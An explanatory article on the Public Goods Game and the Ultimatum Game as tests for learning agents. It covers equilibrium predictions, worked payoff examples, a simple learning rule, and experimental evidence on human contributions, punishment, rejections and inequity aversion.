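# The Public Goods Game and the Ultimatum Game as tests for learning agents

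## The two games and what game theory predicts

The Public Goods Game and the Ultimatum Game are short decision problems from experimental economics. In the Public Goods Game, each member of a group decides how much money to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another player, who either accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Economists use the Public Goods Game to study free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's contributions while contributing little or nothing. They use the Ultimatum Game to study how people divide a gain and how they respond to divisions they find unfair.

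Researchers in artificial intelligence have taken up both games as tests for learning agents, programs that change their behaviour according to the rewards they have received. The rules take a minute to explain, and game theory makes an exact prediction for each game, so a departure from it is easy to see. (People depart from both predictions, often by a wide margin.)

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its standard form, it assumes that every player cares only about their own payoff and reasons without error. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and the Public Goods Game is a standard example.

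### The Public Goods Game

Take $n$ players, each with an endowment of $e$ points. Player $i$ pays some amount $c_i$ between 0 and $e$ into the pot, without seeing what the others pay. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $r$ and gives every player an equal share, so that player $i$ ends with

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n), \qquad m = \frac{r}{n}.$$

The number $m$ is the marginal return: what each player receives for every point that anyone contributes.

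If a player contributes one more point, he gives up that point and gets $m$ points back, so his payoff changes by $m - 1$. The other players' contributions do not affect this change, because they enter the formula as a separate sum. When $m$ is below 1, the change is always a loss, so contributing nothing is the best reply to anything the others might do. Game theorists call such a strategy strictly dominant. Because every player has this same dominant strategy, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

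For the group, the same point costs 1 and brings in $m$ for each of $n$ players, a change of $nm - 1$. That is a gain whenever $m$ is above $1/n$, or in other words whenever the experimenter really does enlarge the pot. So there is a conflict between the player and the group exactly when

$$\frac{1}{n} < m < 1.$$

Within this range, the game is a social dilemma: each player gains by defecting (here, by free-riding), yet all are worse off if everyone defects. Below it, contributions lower the group's total payoff, so nobody has a reason to contribute, for their own sake or the group's. Above it, each point contributed returns more than a point to the contributor, so there is no dilemma.

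For example, if four players have 20 points each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, then $m = 0.4$. This is a dilemma because $m$ lies between the four-player bounds of 0.25 and 1. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 male volunteers at a German university, used this set-up. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

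| Players who contribute all 20 points | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A contributor who stops contributing moves one row down and into the free-rider's column. His payoff rises from 32 to 44 if he starts in the top row, and from 8 to 20 if he was the only contributor. He gains 12 points in every case, while each of the other three players loses 8. When all four reason this way, nobody contributes and each ends with 20 points, instead of the 32 each would have earned if all had contributed.

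*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) separates two reasons for defecting in a two-player dilemma. Greed is the wish to do better than mutual cooperation by exploiting someone who cooperates, and fear is the wish to avoid cooperating alone. Both reasons also apply in the four-player game here, and each is worth 12 points, so a player should free-ride whether or not they expect the others to contribute.

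A different $m$ changes how much a contributor loses on each dollar, but not the prediction. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the experiments, starts with four students who have 5 dollars each and a pot that doubles, so $m$ is 0.5. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to its contributor and 1.50 dollars to the other three together. If all four contribute everything, they go home with 10 dollars each, but the predicted contribution is still zero.

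The prediction that contributing nothing is dominant depends on the payoff being linear. If the pot pays out only once contributions reach a threshold, a player whose contribution would bring the total up to that threshold may gain by making it, so contributing nothing is no longer dominant. Many experiments described as public goods games have such a threshold, so it is worth checking the payoff rule before comparing results.

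No single person invented the public goods game. According to Ledyard, economists studied the problem in theory long before anyone tested it. Lindahl discussed it in 1919, Samuelson stated it as a conjecture in 1954, and Ledyard and Roberts proved the conjecture in 1974. The earliest experiment in his account is Bohm's, published in 1972. The Swedish broadcasting company asked a sample of people from Stockholm how much they would pay to watch an unreleased half-hour comedy programme, which would run only if the stated sums covered a cost of 500 kronor. The programme was a public good, but the experiment was quite different from the modern game, partly because Bohm could not know what the programme was worth to each person.

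Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee came much closer in 1977. They had groups of up to eight people privately mark an X or an O on a card. Choosing X earned a player an extra 9.50 dollars and cost every member of the group, including the chooser, 1.50 dollars. Here $m$ is 1.5 divided by 9.5, or about 0.16, just above the lower bound of 0.125 for eight players. In 1979, Marwell and Ames had high-school students divide tokens between a private and a group account, but their payoff table had a sharp jump, so contributing zero was not a dominant strategy. In 1984, Isaac, Walker and Thomas used the linear version and gave $m$ its usual name in economics, the marginal per capita return.

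### The Ultimatum Game

The Ultimatum Game has two players and, in the running example, 100 points. The proposer offers the responder $p$ points. We can describe the responder by an acceptance threshold $q$, the smallest offer he will take. If $p$ is at least $q$, the proposer gets $100 - p$ and the responder gets $p$. If $p$ is below $q$, both get 0. Although the game has two moves, an offer and an answer, it is a single interaction with no effect on later games.

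Suppose the responder's threshold is 40 and the proposer offers 40. If the proposer raised the offer to 41, he would give up a point for nothing, and if he lowered it to 39, he would lose the 60 points he was about to receive. The responder gets 40 by accepting. A lower threshold would bring him the same 40, and a higher one would bring him nothing. Neither player can gain by changing his strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any offer that exactly equals the threshold. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) therefore points out that every possible division of the sum is an equilibrium outcome. Both players even leave with nothing in the equilibrium where the proposer offers 0 and the responder insists on the full 100. The proposer cannot earn anything against that threshold, and the responder gets nothing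 from an offer of 0 whether he accepts or rejects it.

Nash equilibrium allows every division of the points, so it predicts very little. The usual remedy is to require that threats be credible. Suppose the responder threatens to reject any offer below 40, and the proposer offers 1 anyway. The responder must now choose between 1 point and 0, with no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help him. If he cares only about his own points, he will accept, so his threat is not credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the moment came. This requirement rules out all the generous divisions, because the responder will accept any positive offer and the proposer, knowing this, will offer as little as possible.

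A responder offered 0 gets nothing whether he accepts or refuses, so he is indifferent between the two. When offers must be in whole points, this leaves two subgame-perfect equilibria. The proposer offers 0 and keeps all 100 points if the responder would accept 0, and otherwise offers 1 and keeps 99.

*Ultimatum game* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a game with only two possible offers, one high and one low. There are two equilibria. In one, the proposer makes the low offer to a responder who would accept either. In the other, he makes the high offer to a responder who would accept only that. The second equilibrium depends on the responder refusing the low offer even though this would hurt him, so only the equilibrium with the low offer remains.

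Game theory's prediction is firmer for the Public Goods Game than for the Ultimatum Game. In the Public Goods Game, free-riding is strictly better whatever the other players do. In the Ultimatum Game, a threshold of 40 is only weakly worse than a threshold of 1, because the responder loses points only when a low offer arrives. The proposer's problem is harder still, because his best offer depends on correctly predicting the responder's answer. A player who has never heard of game theory could learn from his own payoffs that free-riding earns more, but he would find it much harder to learn that an offer of 1 is safe.

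Harsanyi has a better claim to the idea of the ultimatum game than Güth, who ran the first experiment on it with two students, Schmittberger and Schwarze. In 1961 Harsanyi used the term "ultimatum games" for bargaining in which one player can bind himself in advance to a demand, and concluded that such a player should make the most extreme demand the rules allow. Güth and Kocher instead trace the experiment to models of alternating offers, such as one that Ståhl published in 1972. Güth reduced these models to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in a theoretical paper in 1976. He got 1,000 German marks for experiments through a workshop in September 1977, and he and his students published the first one in 1982.

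### Is the Ultimatum Game a social dilemma?

Research on multi-agent systems, which are collections of interacting programs, sometimes classes both games as social dilemmas. For example, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014) calls the Ultimatum Game a prime example of a social dilemma. The label is worth checking because it affects what counts as success for a learning agent.

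*Translucent Players* (2014) defines a social dilemma as a game with exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one outcome that maximises the players' total payoff, where every player is better off at the maximum than at the equilibrium. The Public Goods Game fits this definition. In its only equilibrium, nobody contributes and each player gets 20, while the total is highest only when everybody contributes everything and each player gets 32. The Ultimatum Game does not fit. It has a Nash equilibrium for every division, and every accepted division adds up to 100 points, so no single outcome maximises the total. It still does not fit if we count only the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a split of 99 points to 1, because the responder can gain points only if the proposer loses them, so no other outcome is better for both.

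The definition in *Translucent Players* is narrow, as the paper says, but other definitions give the same answer. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), a strict social dilemma has a single equilibrium, at which everyone defects and the total payoff is as low as it can be. The Public Goods Game meets this definition, with a total of 80 points when everyone defects (the bottom row of the table), but the Ultimatum Game does not, because its subgame-perfect equilibrium yields 100 points, the highest total available. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) uses "social dilemma" more loosely, to include many cases in which no alternative stable outcome would make both agents better off, and reserves "Pareto dilemma" for cases in which each agent would gain. The Ultimatum Game does not fit this looser usage either, because the players lose nothing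 collectively at the predicted division, even though their interests conflict.

The underlying difference between the games is what cooperation would involve. In the Public Goods Game, contributing 20 points to the pot produces 32 points for the group but leaves the contributor worse off. A higher offer in the Ultimatum Game moves points from one player to the other without changing the total. Only the responder's acceptance increases the total, and accepting is already in the responder's own interest.

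De Jong and colleagues base the label on a mathematical analogy in *Reward and punishment in minigames* by Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), who study simplified public goods experiments with punishment and reward and obtain the Ultimatum Game as a special case. De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, are more precise, writing that the simplest version of the Ultimatum Game reduces to a public good game with an added sanction. The analogy holds because rejecting an offer is a form of costly punishment. A responder who rejects an offer of 10 gives up 10 points to take 90 away from the proposer. The plain Public Goods Game has no such move, so the Ultimatum Game is related only to the version in which players can punish each other.

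A practical consideration also supports de Jong and colleagues. Their agents start with different offers and thresholds, and they lose points because many offers fall below the responder's threshold. Any strategy that enough agents share counts as a satisfactory outcome. That is a fair description of the task, but the task is to reach an agreement, and no agent has to resist a temptation that would ruin the group.

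Güth and Kocher make the same distinction, drawing on human experiments. A person who contributes to a pot against his own interest may want the group to have more, but that motive cannot explain a responder who rejects a positive offer, because rejection leaves both players with nothing. Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, likewise had to extend a theory that Capraro first proposed for social dilemmas to cover other games, including the Ultimatum Game.

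That leaves "bargaining problem" as the better name, although *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) objects that the game is too lopsided to involve real bargaining. The objection has some force because the responder cannot make a counter-offer, whereas in game theory's standard bargaining problem both players state demands at once and receive them if the sum available covers both. Still, the game is about dividing a gain that needs both players' consent, which most people would call bargaining.

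In the Public Goods Game, the group's total reward, which ranges from 80 to 128 points in the example, measures how much the players contribute. The total in the Ultimatum Game measures only how often the players agree. A population that always settles on a 99 to 1 split earns the same average as one that always settles on 50 to 50, so studies of learning agents need to report offers and acceptance thresholds as well as reward.

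### What a learning agent is

A learning agent has a policy, which is a rule that gives its choice, or the probability of each choice, in every situation it can face. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that in these games is usually the payoff in points. It then adjusts its policy so that choices that brought more reward become more likely. It can learn this way without being told the rules or representing the other player.

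The agents of de Jong and colleagues are a simple case. Such an agent keeps a favourite offer $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ that governs how widely it experiments. It tries out both the favourite and a nearby offer $x$, compares the two rewards $\beta(\mu)$ and $\beta(x)$, and moves the favourite a little:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \lambda \cdot \frac{\beta(x) - \beta(\mu)}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

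where $\lambda$ is a learning rate, which they set to 0.02. (The full rule also adjusts the spread.) Say the favourite offer is 40, the spread is 5 and the trial offer is 35. If the responder accepts both, the proposer earns 60 from the favourite and 65 from the trial, and the favourite drops to 39.98. If the responder accepts 40 but rejects 35, the comparison is 60 against 0, and the favourite rises to 40.24. The rejection moves the agent twelve times as far as the saving did, and de Jong and colleagues in fact cap steps of that size to keep the learning stable. The agent has no notion of fairness or of a credible threat. It has a number that went up or down.

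A learning agent fits game theory's assumption of self-interest better than a person does. It pursues the reward its designer wrote down, so it is self-interested unless the designer chooses otherwise. A human player may care about the other players or about looking decent, and the experimenter can only guess how much. But the agent fits the assumption of rational play less well than a person does, because it does not reason its way to an equilibrium. It may reach one after enough trials, or it may settle on other behavior.

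In the running example, this is hard even though a dominant strategy exists. An agent that cuts its contribution from 20 to 0 gains 12 points, but the other three players' total contribution can vary from 0 to 60, which changes the agent's reward by up to 24 points. The agent can easily cut its contribution and see its reward fall because the others happened to cut theirs in the same round. The advantage of free-riding shows up only in the average over many rounds, and the averages shift if the other players are learning too.

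### Single-stage, repeated and multi-step play

Each game isolates one problem by removing nearly everything else. The Public Goods Game keeps the conflict between a player's own gain and the group's, and the Ultimatum Game keeps the problem of dividing a sum when one player can veto the split. In the single-stage form of either game, the players have no history to react to and no state of the world that their choices could improve or spoil. They cannot talk, and they know exactly what each choice pays. Carrying out a choice takes no skill, since a player contributes 20 points just by deciding to.

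These omissions are substantial. Ledyard counts at least twelve decisions an experimenter makes in setting up even a simple public goods experiment, including whether players may discuss the game, whether contributions are public and whether to run it once or ten times. He reports that each has significantly affected contributions in at least one experiment.

Many studies of "the Public Goods Game" have the same players play it for several rounds, and leaving this detail out causes the most confusion. If everyone knows which round is the last, the prediction for self-interested players is the same as for a single round. They have no reason to contribute in the last round, whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to contribute in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

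With no known last round the prediction can change completely. Let $\delta$ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose each of the four players contributes everything until someone fails to, and after that nobody contributes again. A player who keeps to this earns 32 in every round. One who cheats earns 44 once and then 20 in each later round. Keeping to it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{32}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 44 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

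which works out as $\delta \ge 0.5$. So if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop, full contribution can be an equilibrium among entirely selfish players (and so can no contribution at all). A learning agent's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to future rewards, plays the same part in the formula as $\delta$. A contribution in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence of generosity. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, observe that the typical laboratory design in studies of punishment and reward suppresses the future consequences of what players do today. That makes motives easier to read, and takes the experiment further from most of life.

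Further rounds also change the Ultimatum Game. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which the responder can reject the offer and make a counteroffer, but over a smaller sum. If 25 of the 100 points remain after a rejection, the responder can expect to get nearly all 25 by rejecting, so the predicted opening offer rises from almost nothing to about 25. If 90 points remain, it rises to about 90, which leaves the first player in the weaker position.

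A repeated single-stage game presents the same choice with the same payoffs every time, while a Markov game has a state that changes with the players' actions over many time steps, such as a common stock that shrinks as they draw on it. Cooperation is then a property of a whole policy rather than a single move. Researchers call such a game a sequential social dilemma when its policies are related in the same way as contributing and free-riding in the public goods game. Contributing may take dozens of correct actions in a row, so an agent that contributes little may be free-riding or may not have learned how to contribute. This ambiguity does not arise in the single-stage game, where contributing takes one move.

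## What people do in the laboratory

People who play the Public Goods Game for the first time contribute, on average, about half of what they have. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Every game used the linear payoff rule and ran for at least five rounds, and none let players talk, punish or reward each other. Players contributed an average of 49% of their endowment in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

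With four players and 20 points each, a 49% contribution is 9.8 points. If everyone contributes that much, each player ends with about 26 points, halfway between the 20 that purely selfish players would get and the 32 that full contribution would bring. At the average rate of decline, contributions fall to about 27% by the tenth round. Game theory's prediction of zero is badly wrong at the start but becomes more accurate in later rounds, though cooperation rarely disappears.

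The predicted contribution is zero for every value of $m$ between $1/n$ and 1, but what people contribute depends on $m$. Isaac and Walker showed in the 1980s that groups contribute more when the marginal return is higher, and Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions also decline more slowly. This could reflect either generosity or slower learning. When $m$ is 0.4, a player who contributes all 20 points loses 12 and gives each of the others 8. When $m$ is 0.8, he loses 4 and gives each of the others 16. A generous player therefore has more reason to contribute when $m$ is higher. But a player who has not understood that contributing reduces his own payoff also takes longer to find out, because he loses less.

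### Conditional cooperation

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the four-player game with 20 points and a return of 0.4. They had 44 students in Zurich fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. Each student also named one contribution without knowing what the others would contribute. A die roll then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three contributed the amounts they had named, so any entry in the table could cost a student real money. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain from building a reputation, and a selfish player should have entered 21 zeros.

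Thirteen of the 44 did enter 21 zeros. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Six raised their contributions along with the others' up to about 10 points and then lowered them, and the last three fitted none of these descriptions. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most contributed somewhat less, and 11.9% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average.

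Simple altruism does not produce this pattern. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that in the linear game, a person who cares about the others' earnings, or who enjoys giving for its own sake, should contribute the same amount whatever the others do. Someone who matches the others' contributions must either have a motive that depends on their behaviour, such as fairness or reciprocity, or wrongly believe that his most profitable contribution depends on theirs.

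Fischbacher and colleagues use their result to explain why contributions decline. Suppose three players each match the average that the other three contributed in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start at 10 points, each sees an average of 6.7 and contributes 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. A single free-rider is enough to lower the others' contributions, even though nobody's preferences change. If the three also contribute slightly less than the average, as most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich did, contributions fall even faster.

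This decline is much too steep. The group's average contribution in the example drops from 7.5 points to 5 after one round, a fall of 12.5 percentage points, when the usual fall is 2.4. Real players evidently do not just copy what they saw in the last round. They may revise their expectations slowly, or hope to encourage the others to contribute.

The explanation also assumes that a person's table stays the same with experience. Fischbacher and colleagues had their students fill in a hypothetical table again at the end and got almost identical results, but the students had played no further rounds in between. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that changing beliefs about others alone cannot explain the decline, because people also become less willing to match others' contributions as they gain experience.

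### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the working paper behind a well-known 2000 article, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players give up points to reduce the payoffs of other group members. Players punished free-riders heavily, and more heavily the further the free-riders fell below the group's standard. Contributions were higher than in games without punishment. Selfish players would never punish in a final round, because they would lose points and gain nothing, so the threat of punishment should have no effect on them in earlier rounds either.

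Suppose a player can punish another by spending 1 point to remove 3 of the other's points. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each contributor gets 24 points and the free-rider gets 44. If each contributor then spends 2 points on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. However, the contributors end with only 22 each, and the group's total drops from 116 to 92. Punishment on this scale therefore helps the group only if the threat of it is usually enough to prevent free-riding.

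Punishment creates a second free-rider problem, because every contributor would rather leave the punishing to the others. Many people punish anyway, which is some of the stronger evidence for motives beyond self-interest.

*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compares these two responses to free-riding. It proposes that disapproval loses its effect because people at first treat it as a sign that free-riding will cost them something, then gradually stop responding when no cost follows.

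In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game with punishment in cities in many countries. In some of these cities, players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Some of it may be revenge by people who suspect that high contributors punished them earlier. A player who loses points for contributing as well as for free-riding has little reason to contribute more. The power to punish therefore does not guarantee cooperation even among people, and its success in one student population does not set the standard for humans in general.

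### The dispute over confusion

All of Fischbacher and colleagues' students answered ten control questions correctly before they made their decisions, but some may still have contributed out of confusion. Control questions typically ask players to work out the payoffs in made-up cases, and a person can do this without noticing that contributing nothing is best in every case. Andreoni asked in 1995 whether cooperation in these games came from kindness or confusion, and economists still disagree. According to Burton-Chellew and West, early studies estimated that around half of participants were confused, while later ones using tables like Fischbacher's put the share at 4 to 10%.

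In one test, the players do not know they are in a game with other people. The experimenter tells them to put between 0 and 20 virtual coins into a "black box", which returns an uncertain number of coins. That number comes from the public goods formula and is uncertain because it depends on what other participants put in. Players cannot be generous towards people they do not know about, so if they change what they put in, they must be learning from their own payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West published the original experiment in 2013 and summarise it in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022). Contributions began at about 40 to 50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth and last round, much as they did in the ordinary game, where players knew about each other.

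So the best-known pattern in the human data, in which contributions start near half the endowment and drift downwards, can arise without any social motive. If a learning agent produces the same pattern, that is very weak evidence that it has anything like a concern for fairness. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge, though, that the similarity between the two sets of human results does not prove that players in the ordinary game are confused. A person may start in the middle of the range because they have no idea what a box does, or because they hope for cooperation but do not count on it.

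A more specific prediction concerns how quickly people learn. A player can discover from his own payoffs that contributing is costly only if his contribution has a noticeable effect on them. Burton-Chellew and West therefore calculate how much of the possible range of a player's payoff is under his own control. When $m$ is below 1, this is

$$\text{influence} = \frac{1-m}{(1-m) + m\,(n-1)}.$$

In the four-player game with $m = 0.4$, influence is one third, or 12 points out of a possible 36. It falls as the group grows or as $m$ rises. If confused players learn from their payoffs, contributions should decline more slowly when influence is lower.

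Burton-Chellew and West tested this with black boxes in 2021. In 2022, they replaced the hidden people with hidden computer players that chose at random. The table shows the average number of coins, out of 20, that people contributed in the last round.

| Game | Influence | 16 rounds, hidden people | 16 rounds, hidden computers | 40 rounds, hidden computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, $m = 0.4$ | 43% | 3.0 | 4.7 | – |
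| 3 players, $m = 0.8$ | 11% | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 players, $m = 0.4$ | 12% | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

People learned to contribute little in the game where they had the most influence. In the other two games, they still contributed about half after 16 rounds, and their contributions had fallen only part of the way after 40. A stable contribution level can therefore be a sign of slow learning in both people and programs.

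The 237 ordinary games show the same relation. Contributions declined faster where players had more influence, but this effect was weaker when players could see what the others in their group earned. That fits the learning account, because whoever contributes least always earns the most in the group, and players who see this can learn it from others instead of from their own trials.

Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games in which $m$ was above 1, so that contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. The 255 participants in these games began by contributing an average of 66% of their points. Altruism cannot explain why they held back the rest. Either many of them had misunderstood the payoffs, or some preferred to keep others from gaining.

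The comparison across games rules out fairness less clearly. Burton-Chellew and West assume that the mix of conditional cooperators and free-riders is the same whatever $n$ and $m$ are. But a person with a fixed dislike of taking advantage of others might reasonably match their contributions when this costs 4 points and refuse when it costs 12. Burton-Chellew and West did test versions in which cooperators are more patient when contributions do more good, and the learning account fitted better than any of them. Still, these are averages from different studies, and a correlation between them is only indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

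Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, used a more direct method. They had 616 participants in Lausanne play the four-player game, again with 20 points and $m = 0.4$, for nine rounds in fixed groups. After each round, players saw their own earnings, the others' contributions, both, or neither, depending on their group. A player who fully understands the game can work out his earnings from the contributions, so showing him his earnings as well should not change how he plays.

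In a public goods experiment, contributions fell faster when players saw their earnings. They fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only the others' contributions. When players saw both, contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster than when they saw only the others' contributions. Seeing the others' contributions did not significantly speed up the decline compared with seeing nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that disappointed conditional cooperators drive the decline.

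The same participants also played one round with computers that chose at random before the main game, and another after it. Burton-Chellew and Guérin told them that no other person would gain or lose by their decision. Even so, 82% contributed something in the round before the main game, and the average contribution was 8.2 points. At the end, only 25% correctly answered that a player who wants to maximise his earnings in a single round does not need to consider what the others contribute. When asked about their motives in the rounds with people, 54% chose making as much money as possible, 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% chose helping the group at their own expense.

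This is good evidence that misunderstanding is common, but contributing to a computer is an imperfect measure of it. Of the 153 people who correctly answered the question about the best strategy, 75 (about half) still contributed something in the final round with computers, compared with 77% of everyone else. These 75 people apparently knew the right answer but did not act on it. Some may have carried over a habit from the games with people, or contributed a few points out of curiosity. Burton-Chellew and West note that games with computers cannot rule out a psychological urge to help even a machine, which is one reason they prefer the black box.

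The dispute extends to conditional cooperation itself. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they fill in the contribution table for a game with computers, and about half still appear to be conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several rules of behaviour and found that trying to increase one's own income fitted individual players best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the experimenters made the consequences of contributing clearer by showing players what the others earned. However, this may do more than remove confusion. Contributors also see how much free-riders are making at their expense, and may stop contributing out of resentment.

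Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, answered the first black-box experiment by arguing that evidence from other treatments, different cultures and studies of the brain favours deliberate cooperation over mistakes. Experiments that vary the returns offer more specific support, because conditional cooperators in them match others' contributions only when contributing makes the group better off overall. People who had misread the payoffs would have no reason to make this distinction. Gächter (2007), who did as much as almost anyone to establish the idea of conditional cooperation, nevertheless accepts in his review *Conditional Cooperation* that errors are important and help to explain why contributions usually decline.

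Confusion probably explains a good part of what students contribute in the first round, and learning probably explains a good part of the decline in later rounds. Confusion is a much weaker explanation for punishment, since confused players would be unlikely to target the lowest contributors so accurately. It is weaker still for rejections in the Ultimatum Game, where a responder only has to understand that 10 points are more than none.

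### Offers and rejections

When Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, proposers offered far more than the minimum, and some responders turned down money. Hundreds of later experiments have confirmed both results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 37 studies in 2004 and found that proposers offered about 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected about 16% of offers.

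A proposer who offers 40 out of 100 points, far more than the predicted 0 or 1, may be selfish rather than generous. If every responder accepts 40, he earns 60. An offer of 20 would leave him 80 if accepted, so it earns him more on average only if more than three-quarters of responders accept it. Responders often reject offers below 30%, and a proposer who expects this may offer 40 purely to protect his own share.

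The dictator game helps to separate generosity from the fear of rejection. One player divides the sum and the other must accept the split, so a purely selfish player would keep everything. Many dictators give something, but on average they give less than proposers offer, so part of an ultimatum offer is a precaution against rejection. The effect was particularly large in Bolton and Zwick (1995), where removing responders' power to punish raised the share of outcomes that fitted the selfish prediction from 30% to nearly 100%. Hiding the players' choices from the experimenter raised it only to 46%. Charness and Gneezy (2008) found that telling people the other player's surname made dictators more generous but had no such effect on ultimatum proposers, who already had a strategic reason to offer a decent share.

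Fear of rejection explains the offers only because responders do reject, and the rejections still need an explanation. The suggestion that the sums are too small to matter is partly right. People will give up money to refuse an unfair share, but only up to a limit, and the stakes have to be very high before rejection stops. Responders in Indonesia turned down offers worth 30 dollars, about two weeks' wages. But when Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes to as much as 40 weeks' wages in an experiment in India, published in 2011, the rejection rate approached zero. Their instructions told proposers that a responder who only wanted money should accept any positive offer, which probably encouraged low offers and so gave responders more chances to reject.

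What counts as an unfair share also varies from place to place. Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the game. In some societies, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them as normal. In societies with strong traditions of gift-giving, proposers often made high offers and responders were more likely to reject them, perhaps because accepting a large gift affects a person's status. Equal splits are most common among participants from Western, industrialised countries. The "human" offers of 40 or 50% that researchers compare with a learning agent's offers therefore usually come from students in a fairly narrow part of the world.

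With experience, students move towards the selfish prediction in the Public Goods Game but not in the Ultimatum Game. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students divide 10 points in each of 100 rounds. Students kept the same role throughout but met a randomly chosen partner each round. The proposer made an offer and the responder named the lowest offer he would accept, and each then saw the other's choice. The average offer was 4.97 points, and the average lowest acceptable offer was 4.79. Play moved towards equal shares, except for a short phase at the end when players tolerated less equal ones.

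Avrahami and colleagues explain this by which side adapts first. After a rejection, the proposer can see that a higher offer would have earned him something, and the responder can see that a lower threshold would have. If responders lower their thresholds first, proposers never need to raise their offers, and play drifts towards unequal division. If proposers raise their offers first, responders no longer face low offers and have no reason to lower their thresholds. In this experiment the proposers adapted, helped by the many players who insisted on equal shares throughout (27 of the 64 proposers and 21 of the 64 responders). The students had all taken part in ultimatum experiments before, so they may have arrived expecting an even split. The result nevertheless shows that players can learn from their payoffs for 100 rounds without approaching the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Learning models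 fitted to ultimatum data can reproduce such behaviour.

### A model of inequity aversion

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula intended to cover both games. They assume that people want money but dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. If player $i$ earns $x_i$, his utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

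The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much player $i$ minds earning less than others, and $\beta_i$ how much he minds earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta_i$ is no larger than $\alpha_i$ and lies between 0 and 1. Within these limits, the weights can differ from player to player, and a purely selfish player has both at zero.

In the Ultimatum Game, suppose a responder receives an offer of $p$ points, less than half of the 100. If he accepts, he is behind by $100 - 2p$, so his utility is $p - \alpha(100 - 2p)$. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of 0. He therefore accepts when

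$$\frac{p}{100} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is one third of the 100 points. An offer of 33 is worth $33 - 34 = -1$ to the responder, so he rejects it, and an offer of 34 is worth $34 - 32 = 2$, so he accepts. The threshold is 25 points when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 40 when $\alpha$ is 2, and it never reaches 50 however large $\alpha$ becomes. In this model, rejecting an offer below the threshold is rational, so a threat to reject it is credible.

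The proposer's choice depends on $\beta$, the weight he puts on his dislike of being ahead. Each extra point he offers lowers his own payoff by 1 point and his lead by 2, so he offers half if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and as little as he thinks the responder will accept if it is below 0.5. A population with varied weights will make many offers between about a third and a half, as people do.

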